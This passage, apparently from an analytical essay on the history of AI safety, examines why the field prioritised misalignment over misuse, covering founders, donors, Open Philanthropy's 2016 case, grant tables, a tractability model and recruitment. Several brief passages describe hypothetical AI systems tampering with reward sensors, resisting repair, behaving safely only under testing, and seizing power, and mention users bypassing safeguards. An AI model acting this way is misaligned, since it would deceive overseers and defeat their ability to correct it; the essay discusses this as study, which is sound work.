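The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking it with a grain of salt. They did not state how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Still, other evidence from the time suggests that nanotechnology was an established concern alongside AI. On the last morning of the conference, Yudkowsky spoke about AI, and Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology spoke about molecular manufacturing. That November, their center and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) sponsored another conference on catastrophic risks, held in California. Bostrom (2009) still named nanotechnology, with biotechnology and machine intelligence, as a source of existential risk.

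A few years later it had largely disappeared from the discussion. In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, named three technologies too powerful for humanity to manage by learning from its mistakes: nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI.

This has at least three plausible explanations. First, people may have been following the evidence, since AI systems began to make rapid progress around 2012 while self-replicating robots remained a distant prospect. Second, nanotechnology may have become part of the AI scenario. Bostrom had suggested in 2002 that a superhuman intelligence could perfect nanotechnological designs, in which case preventing a dangerous AI would also prevent the weapons it could design. Third, the worry about nanotechnology may have lacked rich patrons. The main early donors to work on AI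 risk had made their money in software and the internet, and they may have found it easier to imagine danger from computers than from nanotechnology.

The career of the engineer K. Eric Drexler fits the first two explanations. He had done more than anyone to publicize nanotechnology and its dangers, yet he later joined the Future of Humanity Institute and wrote about AI. Nanotechnology's high ranking in 2002 may also have owed something to the work's first audience. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom called the work an expanded version of a talk at a gathering of Foresight, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare the world for nanotechnology. If the audience did matter, the field picked up this worry partly from its surroundings and later dropped it.

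The founders' worry about nanotechnology gradually faded, which is evidence against the simplest kind of founder effect, in which later members keep whatever the founders feared. The evidence would be stronger if someone had written down reasons for dropping the worry at the time, because it could also have faded if the people who held it retired or never found successors.

Bostrom's concern about power concentration, that a small group could control the first superintelligence, got little attention in the following years. Unlike the danger from nanorobots, it had not become less plausible, and every advance in AI brought the possibility closer. Later members should therefore have kept this concern whether they re-examined the founders' list or inherited it, so something else must have led them to focus on one kind of AI danger over another.

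### Donors, a book and a conference

For most of this period the field was tiny. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early review, put the yearly budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became its first investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another major donor to MIRI and later helped found the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge.

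Tallinn has said that he came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays. Yudkowsky had therefore persuaded a donor rather than adapted to what the donor already wanted, and Tallinn's money expanded work on a concern that already existed. A donor who had come to AI from another direction might have funded something else, but hardly any such donors were looking at AI's long-term dangers at the time.

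Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a much larger public. Campos and Schiff describe the book as drawing largely on ideas that had emerged at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also expands into a book-length argument what Bostrom's earlier work had covered in one paragraph in a list of dangers. The book reuses his example of a machine that consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, which is now the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture.

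In a review, Open Philanthropy recommended the book to newcomers as the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI, though it did not endorse all of it. It also wrote that the use of AI as a weapon or a tool of social control had "not been a major focus" for MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It added that these dangers had received less analysis but seemed potentially as important as loss of control. This judgement came from a conversation with Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu and an adviser to the foundation. He suggested that the power AI could give to governments and other organizations might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, and one of the hardest to address.

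Amodei's remark is good evidence of an imbalance, because he made it at the time and knew the field well. It also suggests how the imbalance could sustain itself. A student who wanted to work on AI risk in 2015 could find several hundred pages and a set of open problems on why a superintelligence might pursue the wrong goals, but much less on how a government might use AI to stay in power permanently. The student might therefore start with misalignment without thinking it the greater danger.

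In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for a three-day meeting on the future of AI, which Tallinn paid for. The participants produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,600 people signed the letter, including leading AI researchers. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research, about five times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in a year.

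Musk gave the letter as his reason for the gift. In the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he pointed to the leading AI researchers who were calling safety important and said he agreed with them. But he was already an adviser to CSER, and in August 2014 he had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The founding network had reached him before the letter, though the researchers' support probably affected when he gave and how much.

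### What the 2015 grants paid for

Two early decisions limited what Musk's gift could support. When the gift became public, CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. The call for proposals then defined robust AI with the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) quotes. Like the definitions of AI safety that refer to unintended behaviour, this phrase leaves out misuse. The call also asked for AI that benefits society, so it did not rule out work on misuse, but technical researchers reading it would naturally have proposed ways to prevent unintended behaviour.

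About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. The Future of Life Institute funded 37 projects with Musk's money and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. It has reported the total awarded as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, while the amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million. It did not sort the projects by threat model, but their titles and the summaries in its announcement and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* allow a rough classification.

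| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems' goals, values and ethics, and ways to oversee them | 13 | $2.05 million | 31% |
| Making AI systems reliable, verifiable or understandable | 8 | $1.46 million | 22% |
| A research centre on AI strategy and policy under Bostrom | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Forecasting, law, economics and coordination | 10 | $1.06 million | 16% |
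| Weapons, security and threats to the financial system | 3 | $0.44 million | 6% |
| Training in reasoning and rationality | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

The projects on goals and on reliability, which dealt with behaviour that nobody intends, together received just over half of the money, about eight times as much as the projects on weapons, security and finance. No title mentions biological weapons or the seizure of political power.

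Even the 6% figure for misuse may be too high. The weapons project, under Heather Roff at the University of Denver, studied how to keep autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which is partly a worry about machines acting without people. The project on the financial system may have been as much about accidents as about attacks. The figure for unintended behaviour should also be read with care, because much of the work on reliability concerned ordinary engineering, such as checking the software in cars and aircraft, and had little to do with machines that escape control. Only the projects on goals and values, at 31%, come close to the founders' concern, and some of those were about teaching machines everyday ethics.

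Only part of the money went to the founders' friends. Grants to Bostrom's centre, MIRI, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization close to MIRI, made up 30% of the total. About 70% of the rest still paid for work on unintended behaviour. Some of these recipients, such as Christiano at Berkeley, had personal ties to the network, but many were established professors at universities such as Stanford, Duke and Carnegie Mellon.

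These professors' projects are weak evidence that outsiders shared the founders' priority. Computer scientists had studied reliability and verification for decades, and a funder was now offering to pay for this work. Their proposals show what they could contribute, but not necessarily what they feared most. The institute did not publish the rejected proposals, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether few people proposed work on misuse or reviewers rejected it.

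The Future of Life Institute had broader concerns than its grants suggest. In the same year it organized an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which over 22,000 people signed, and another on inequality in the digital economy. It also began looking for ways to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Its leaders treated weapons mainly as a matter for public campaigns and unintended behaviour mainly as a matter for research, so judging the institute by its research grants alone underestimates its concern about deliberate harm.

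### Founders who feared suffering more than extinction

The Foundational Research Institute offers a better test because it was founded on different values. It grew out of the effective altruism movement in Switzerland in 2013 and took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Its founders, including the essayist Brian Tomasik, wanted above all to prevent suffering on an enormous scale. They were broadly part of the founding network and knew Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments well, so differences in information cannot explain much of what followed.

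People who mainly want to prevent suffering rank AI catastrophes differently from Bostrom. His central concern was that humanity would lose its whole future, as it would if a misaligned system killed everyone quickly. For them, a world in which a powerful agent causes suffering on purpose, perhaps to carry out a threat against a rival or because a cruel ruler enjoys it, would be much worse than an empty one.

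The group's work has followed this reasoning. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, examines how advanced AI systems acting for different parties might threaten, bargain with or fight one another. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann wrote at length about the danger of sadistic or psychopathic people gaining power, citing dictators such as Hitler and Stalin. In 2021 the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures), a Swiss funder with ties to the group, committed $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people.

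So different founders produced a lasting difference in priorities, as a founder effect would predict. But the difference follows from the founders' values, and people who shared those values and compared the dangers carefully would have reached the same priorities. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that founders passed on their values than that they passed on habits or unexamined beliefs.

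The same reasoning applies to most of the field. For anyone who gives priority to existential risks, as Bostrom did, a danger that might kill everyone outranks one that might kill a hundred million people, however carefully the two are compared. Newcomers who accepted that priority had already partly decided which dangers to work on.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is one small group, so its example is limited evidence. It also stayed closer to misalignment than its emphasis on malicious actors might suggest, because conflict between AI systems is partly a technical question about how those systems behave. It may also have chosen neglected topics because larger organizations were already working on alignment.

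### The 2018 report on malicious use

The early institutes did work on misuse, though critics sometimes claim they ignored it. The clearest example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which 26 authors published in February 2018 after a workshop in Oxford the year before. Its two lead authors, Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. The others included Amodei, who had by then moved to OpenAI, and three recipients of the 2015 grants: Roff, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt.

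The report covers attacks on computer systems, physical attacks, for example with drones, and political uses such as surveillance and propaganda. It recommends that researchers consider how others might misuse their work and sometimes hold back from publishing it openly. People at the center of the field put serious effort into the report, which shows that the founding institutes had some interest in the risk of deliberate harm.

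The report is weaker evidence that the institutes gave misuse equal weight. It covered only AI that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so it contained little about the far more capable systems that worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A reader could conclude that misuse was the present problem and misalignment the future one, which would leave the field's priorities intact, since it cared most about distant and extreme dangers. The report also came three years after Amodei had pointed out the gap. By then the institutes had grown and hired people with backgrounds in policy and security, so the report shows that they could broaden their interests but reveals little about what their founders had initially emphasized.

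### How much the founders explain

The founders strongly influenced what the field studied. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a field concerned with AI's dangers might well have begun with surveillance, autonomous weapons or unemployment, all of which worried other people in 2015. Campos and Schiff point out that researchers still use terms that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had emphasized, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it).

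The founders' influence on the choice between threat models is harder to establish. Bostrom had listed malicious actors and a tyrannical group in control of AI as well as faulty goals, and the field could have focused on any of these. The founders were most effective at passing on their concern about faulty goals, the danger they had worked out in most detail. They may have concentrated on it because they thought it the worst, in which case later members inherited a considered judgement. Another possible reason is that it raised questions a philosopher or programmer could pursue alone, without access to governments or armies.

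Amodei told Open Philanthropy that he thought the use of AI by powerful organizations was a very serious problem but very hard to do anything about. Someone who agreed could decide that money was better spent on misalignment because it was so hard to make progress on the other problem. That decision would be deliberate even if the founders had supplied the options.

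## The case that misalignment was chosen deliberately

Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a major priority is the best documented in the field's early history. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, published his criteria, probabilities and doubts in 2016. If people in the field chose its priorities by comparing the options, the comparison should appear in these documents. But the foundation had to decide both whether to work on AI risk at all and how to divide that work among AI's dangers.

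### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky was sceptical at first. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence of results and later gave rise to Open Philanthropy. He recalls in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that he met people that year from the circle that became effective altruism, who introduced him to Yudkowsky's views. He accepted that very powerful AI was possible and that its goals would not necessarily match human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he took this as a sign that experts had strong objections, even if he didn't know what they were. He also doubted the judgement of MIRI's staff because they thought they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else.

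Karnofsky looked harder at MIRI from 2011, when GiveWell was starting to consider projects without proven results and donors were asking him about MIRI more often. In 2012 he published a long critique on LessWrong. Its main technical argument was that advanced AI might work as a "tool" rather than an "agent". A tool finds the best route to the airport and shows it to you, while an agent drives you there. If tools could provide most of AI's benefits, people would have less reason to build systems that act on their own goals. Friends in technical jobs found the distinction intuitive, and Karnofsky guessed that it was the experts' unspoken objection.

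This guess implied that experts would raise a strong objection once they had to respond to the argument. After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked on AI told him that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the subject or feared looking unserious, and had no particular reasons for dismissing it. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 convinced him that experts had no strong hidden objections.

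The technical half of his critique had also weakened. He was learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it seemed this method might make agents easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he believed that misalignment was a real risk.

Much of this fits deliberate prioritization. Karnofsky took a public position, had a specific explanation for the experts' silence, and dropped that explanation when events contradicted it. The evidence includes what he wrote at the time as well as his later recollections. He published the critique in 2012, and in June 2014 he wrote that the lack of activity was probably not justified, though he was not yet sure.

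Other steps depended on whom Karnofsky knew. He first heard the argument from acquaintances, learned what AI researchers thought of it largely through friends, and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them, and a housemate can answer objections that an essay doesn't address.

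Karnofsky's reasoning also had a gap. If experts have never thought about a danger, their silence is not evidence for or against it. He concluded that the subject had no real experts and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He decided to give more weight to arguments popular among effective altruists. But most people who spend years thinking about a danger already believed in it when they started, so anyone who defers to them will tend to inherit the founders' concerns.

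Throughout his account, Karnofsky asks whether misalignment is a real danger, not whether it is worse than a dictator controlling AI. He does not mention anyone making a comparable case to him about the danger of misuse. This matters because the foundation deliberately gave great weight to individual leaders' judgement. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his own change of mind a major factor in the foundation's decision to take on this work.

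### The four premises of the 2016 case

Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's full argument in May 2016. He applied the foundation's three criteria for comparing causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much effort can help). The argument depends on four premises: that transformative AI might arrive soon, that it could cause a catastrophe, that too few people were working to prevent one, and that useful work was already possible.

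"Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within 20 years. The median respondent in a survey of leading researchers had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2024, but Karnofsky suspected that many answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers who were close friends of his. They and three others were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list did not look especially long, and many of its problems seemed likely to share solutions.

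The strongest objection is that outsiders could not check any of this. The advisers were few and unrepresentative, the conversations were private, and AI researchers' forecasts before the mid-1970s had been far too optimistic. Some prominent researchers also disagreed, including Andrew Ng, who compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky admitted that his post could not be highly convincing to readers who had not heard the conversations. He replied that he had found no systematic argument for Ng's view and that forecasts since the 1970s had been fairly cautious. He also named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems.

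Half of the 20 years have now passed, and this premise has held up well. Karnofsky suggested that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, might be enough. Since then a single family of systems, large language models, has learned to write software, translate, analyse documents and solve difficult mathematical problems. In 2016 Karnofsky thought logical reasoning was a weakness of deep learning, but by the summer of 2025 these systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI can yet do the work that made up most of the world's jobs in 2016 unaided, which was one of his tests for transformative AI. But he claimed only a 10% chance by 2036, and there is more reason to believe that now than there was in 2016. The same progress makes both misuse and misalignment more urgent.

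Karnofsky argued for the second premise, catastrophic stakes, separately for each danger. He thought terrorists or an authoritarian government might use AI to develop some enormously powerful technology, and he called the potential damage from such misuse "nearly limitless". By "accidents" he meant catastrophes caused by misalignment. He thought their overall likelihood was not high, because he expected people to take precautions, but that the stakes could make even a low likelihood important.

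Critics can accept that accidents will happen but deny that a misaligned system would try to take over the world. The usual argument for expecting a takeover attempt is that power helps with almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines an objection to this argument by the philosopher Sharadin. He argues that an AI compares the actions open to it, and that extreme power may serve its goal no better than moderate power. Trying to seize extreme power also has drawbacks.

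Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" requires limited resources, but "maximize pleasure" has no limit, and companies have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. If the system is far more capable than people, a takeover might also have little downside for it. They consider the argument for takeover credible but would want extensive experimental evidence before calling it sound.

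The third premise, neglect, was easier to support in 2016. A few small organizations worked on AI's potential risks, and the other large private donor, Musk, had turned his attention to OpenAI. The best objection was that well-funded companies had started to show interest and might soon do everything worth doing. Karnofsky had worried in 2015 that whatever had persuaded him had persuaded everyone else too. He replied that the foundation had surveyed the field and still found major gaps. Few researchers worked on the open technical problems, and few institutions with policy expertise were thinking about transformative AI. Among the policy questions, he was particularly interested in how to minimize misuse.

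Tractability had long been Karnofsky's main reservation. He worried that the AI of the 2030s might have so little in common with the AI of 2016 that early research would be useless, or that later researchers might do the important work anyway when the dangers were closer. But he argued that transformative AI was more likely to resemble existing systems if it came within 20 years, and that even if the first projects failed, they would train people whom the field would need later.

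He also described technical problems that researchers could already study. A system can learn to play a video game by earning a reward for a high score. A more capable system acting outside the game could tamper with the sensor that reports its reward and then resist anyone who tried to repair it. It might look safe in every test and do this only once it had enough access to the real world.

A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) gave another reason to start early. If AI arrives soon, people will have had less time to work on its dangers, and the first work on a problem usually achieves more than later work. An extra year of effort is therefore worth more if AI comes soon than if it comes late, so early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify.

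### Accidents and misuse in the same documents

The first three premises do not favour misalignment over misuse. Transformative AI is equally likely to arrive soon whichever danger one fears, the stakes are catastrophic either way, and misuse was at least as neglected. Someone could accept Karnofsky's whole case and still fund only work to keep AI away from dictators. Only tractability could be a reason to prioritise one danger over the other, and Karnofsky was more confident about technical work on accidents than about work on misuse.

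Open Philanthropy's 2015 review called misuse potentially as important as loss of control, and listed the comparative size of the two risks among its questions for further investigation. In May 2016, Karnofsky put both misuse and accidents in the group with the very highest stakes, without saying which risk was larger. His reservations included the possibility that catastrophic accidents will prove easy to prevent, but no similar doubt about misuse. However, he warned against letting misuse dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

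In the same post, he did make such a comparison for mass unemployment, giving three reasons to pay it less attention than accidents or misuse: it would probably develop slowly enough for people to respond, its worst outcomes were less extreme, and more people were already working on it. He wrote no similar passage comparing accidents with misuse.

He also explained why he chose AI over other causes. He considered advances in biology, very cheap clean energy, pandemics and the molecular manufacturing that Bostrom had feared in 2002. Apart from pandemics, he thought few of these developments were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years, and he noted that fast progress in AI could speed up almost any of them. Few other documents from the period give a reason for putting AI ahead of nanotechnology. The documents are therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy chose AI deliberately,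 but much weaker evidence that it deliberately chose misalignment over misuse.

Karnofsky gave one argument that could justify starting with misalignment. Researchers disagreed widely about how hard accidents would be to prevent, and technical work would help to settle the question. If accidents turned out to be easy to prevent, people could turn to misuse; if not, the technical work would be extremely valuable. On this view, the early emphasis on misalignment was a fully deliberate choice, made partly to find out what to prioritize next. But the plan only works if someone checks the findings and redirects funding accordingly, and Karnofsky did not say what result would justify doing so.

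The early grants favoured misalignment more than Karnofsky's ranking did. Open Philanthropy's first grant for AI risk was its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition. A panel of outside experts chose the projects, so the competition's emphasis on unintended behaviour is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's own preferences. Better evidence is the grant of about $5.6 million it made in August 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Russell leads and which works mainly on alignment.

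Later grants are harder to classify. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, which was not tied to any single threat model. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies how AI affects national security. This was a large investment in the kind of policy expertise Karnofsky had called for, though it came almost three years after his post. The foundation also ran a separate programme on pandemics and biological weapons, so a count of AI grants might miss a grant that made it harder for terrorists to use AI to build a pathogen.

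### How much more tractable misalignment would have to be

A simple model shows what someone would have to believe to defend a heavy emphasis on misalignment. Suppose the field wants to prevent as much catastrophe as possible and considers all AI catastrophes equally bad. The best division of effort then depends on how likely each danger is, how tractable it is, and how quickly the returns to additional work diminish.

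Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argued that in a field with many different problems, each doubling of resources tends to bring the same additional benefit, because people solve the easiest problems first. For example, US spending on drug development has grown exponentially, while the number of drugs approved each year has stayed roughly constant.

Let *p* be the probability that a danger causes a catastrophe, *t* its tractability and *x* the effort put into preventing it. If returns are logarithmic, the benefit of the work is *p* × *t* × log *x*, and a little extra effort adds a benefit proportional to *p* × *t* / *x*. Moving effort from a danger where this figure is lower to one where it is higher increases the total benefit. The best division of effort makes the figure equal for all dangers, so each danger's share is proportional to *p* × *t*.

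In the 2020 survey of safety researchers, the median respondent put half of the probability on misalignment. Nobody has a reliable count of how much of the field's effort goes there, but suppose it is 75%. Misalignment then gets three times as much effort as all other dangers combined, despite being only as probable. That split is best only if misalignment is also three times as tractable. If all the dangers were equally tractable, half of the effort should go to misalignment, and under the assumed split an additional researcher would do three times as much good by working on something else.

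Returns may diminish more slowly in a young field. Cotton-Barratt cites research in which the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in new fields, and with its logarithm in mature ones. If returns follow the square root of effort, the best shares are proportional to the square of *p* × *t*, so the same advantage justifies a larger imbalance than it would under logarithmic returns. The table treats all the other dangers as one field and assumes that together they are as probable as misalignment.

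| Tractability of misalignment compared with other dangers | Best share for misalignment with logarithmic returns | Best share with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Half as tractable | 33% | 20% |
| Equally tractable | 50% | 50% |
| 1.7 times as tractable | 63% | 75% |
| 3 times as tractable | 75% | 90% |
| 5 times as tractable | 83% | 96% |

A threefold difference in tractability, in either direction, is easy to imagine. The forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double their resources. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need about a thousand times the resources for the same 10% chance, and few problems worth considering are that hard. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable, and problems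 that easy are also rare. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of 100 of one another.

Such a difference could go either way, so anyone who defends the 75% share has to argue for it. Karnofsky's post contains some points that could support the argument, but no ratio. Amodei and Todd remarked that it was hard to make progress on the other dangers or to employ many people to work on them. Their remarks also suggest that misalignment is more tractable, but don't show that it is three times as tractable.

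There is also evidence in the other direction. A comment under the post on tractability quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that the institute saw no "promising angle of attack on the core problem". People who think alignment is extremely hard will assign misalignment a high probability, but they should also expect each additional researcher to achieve less, so they do not necessarily have the strongest case for spending more.

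The model may also fail where small efforts achieve almost nothing. Another commenter notes that doubling a COVID vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would not have given anyone a noticeable chance of vaccinating the world, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Some work against misuse may be similar. A treaty on military AI achieves little until the major powers join it, so a small field could try for years, see no progress and wrongly conclude that the problem is intractable at any scale.

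Effort from outside the field could also justify the 75% share, even if misalignment is no more tractable than the other dangers. Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies already try to stop terrorists and hostile states, and some of their work also protects against the misuse of AI. Suppose that for every 100 units of effort in the field, outsiders contribute 50, all on dangers other than misalignment. If misalignment and the other dangers are equally probable and equally tractable, each side should get 75 of the 150 units. Outsiders already supply 50 of the 75 units for the other dangers, so the field should supply the remaining 25 and put its other 75 into misalignment.

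That defence offers little protection against a government that wants to use AI to rule without elections, because police forces and armies answer to governments.

### Whether alignment makes misuse easier

The model treats the dangers as separate, so work on one leaves the others unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the dangers are connected. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. A misaligned AGI may take control from humanity, while an aligned one gives whoever directs it more power than any existing technology does, which they could use to dominate everyone else. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores his instructions, so success at alignment seems to make this kind of misuse possible.

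The philosopher Friederich argued in 2023 that this follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because they think the risk depends on whose goals the system shares. An AGI that gave weight to the interests of everyone who could be harmed would not help one group subjugate the rest. Alignment also comes in degrees, and some systems might be aligned well enough to prevent a takeover without being easy to misuse. They conclude that the trade-off is real but varies with the circumstances, and is not an inescapable dilemma.

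In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Companies use this method to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness makes misuse harder, but a helpful and honest model is also more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Users regularly get around the safeguards, which can also be removed with a small amount of further training.

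A system's designers don't need such tricks, because they can use the same methods to give the system whatever goals they like. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) introduced one such method, in which a model's feedback comes from another AI, and acknowledged that it would make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Corrigibility has a similar drawback, since a system that lets people correct its goals may also let the wrong people change them.

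This argument has limits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Some safety research seems to avoid the trade-off. Work on robustness, for example, tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, which makes it harder for users to trick the system into helping them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think that many policies, such as independent risk assessments before release and measures to slow competitive races between developers, would reduce both dangers.

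Poor alignment can also make misuse easier. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods, but argues against halting alignment research, partly because criminals and terrorists can more easily exploit models that lack safeguards. Whether alignment research raises or lowers the risk of misuse therefore depends on the technique and on who controls the system.

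Where the trade-off exists, it changes the allocation example. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that some alignment research lowers the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point but raises the risk of catastrophic misuse by 0.4 points. Its net benefit is 0.6 points, so misalignment is only 60% as tractable as it first appeared. To justify 75% of the effort under logarithmic returns, misalignment would have to appear five times as tractable as the other dangers instead of three times.

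A full comparison of misalignment and misuse would have to consider that alignment may make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a "near universal lack of appreciation" of this possibility, and Karnofsky's 2016 post does not discuss it. He expected technical work on accidents to help against misuse indirectly, by showing whether people could safely turn their attention to misuse.

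## Hiring and training through networks

Most people who now work on AI safety joined the field after Karnofsky made his case in 2016. If the people who introduced them to the field, trained them and hired them already put misalignment first, those people could pass on that priority without arguing for it.

Hiring and training through networks keep the field focused on misalignment partly through selection. A forum about misaligned superintelligence mostly attracts readers who find the subject gripping, and an organization that advertises there will hire from among them. Training also draws in people who were undecided. A student who spends three months on a mentor's project about deceptive AI leaves with a paper, a referee and some skill in that subject, so her next job will probably involve it too. Referrals strengthen both effects because people recommend those they have worked with.

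This can all happen in good faith. An employer who needs someone to study deception has good reason to prefer a candidate who thinks deception matters. The field as a whole becomes less balanced only if nearly all employers recruit from the same pool.

### How people enter the field

A team at Coefficient Giving funds programmes that draw people into the field and train them. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of the foundation's grantmaking capacity for AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by team member Asya, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents named, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their careers.

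| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |

At most 15% of respondents credited Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's writing, so the founders reached most respondents indirectly, if at all. Student groups and career advisers recruited many more, and 60% of respondents named a programme or organization that Asya's team was funding.

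The team chose the respondents, partly to evaluate its own grants. Someone who came to AI risk through the army or a human rights organization probably had little chance of taking part. The survey also covered people who work on other catastrophic risks, and the published results don't show which danger respondents feared most before and after they joined. The results are good evidence that people this funder knows usually enter the field through the network, but not that the network turned anyone towards misalignment.

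Asya also collected career stories from people whose work she considers important. In 2015, someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He studied machine learning to prepare for safety research and joined MATS, a research fellowship, in early 2023. There he decided that deceptive alignment was the biggest problem and that nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo Research to build them. A book from the founding network brought him into the field, but he chose his topic because it seemed large and neglected, much as Karnofsky chose AI.

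Other newcomers argued back. Catherine, whom a grantmaker recruited from Oxford's effective altruism group, became interested in AI safety by disputing it with friends there. Aric left a 2022 workshop convinced that AI safety was very important but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to address it, so recruits can evidently accept the cause and still doubt their teachers' approach.

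People with long careers elsewhere have more trouble entering the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals who called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and technology. Some of the difficulty comes from the subject itself, but a field that absorbs students more easily than lawyers and officials will have fewer members who learned about danger in government or the courts.

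### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, studied these routes with colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues analysed four sites where the community does this:

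- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

They argue that these practices reinforce one another. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon make a career in safety look urgent. People who take up that career write papers and discuss them on the forums, while prize sponsors decide which questions to reward with money. Members of the community then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations, where they continue to influence the wider debate.

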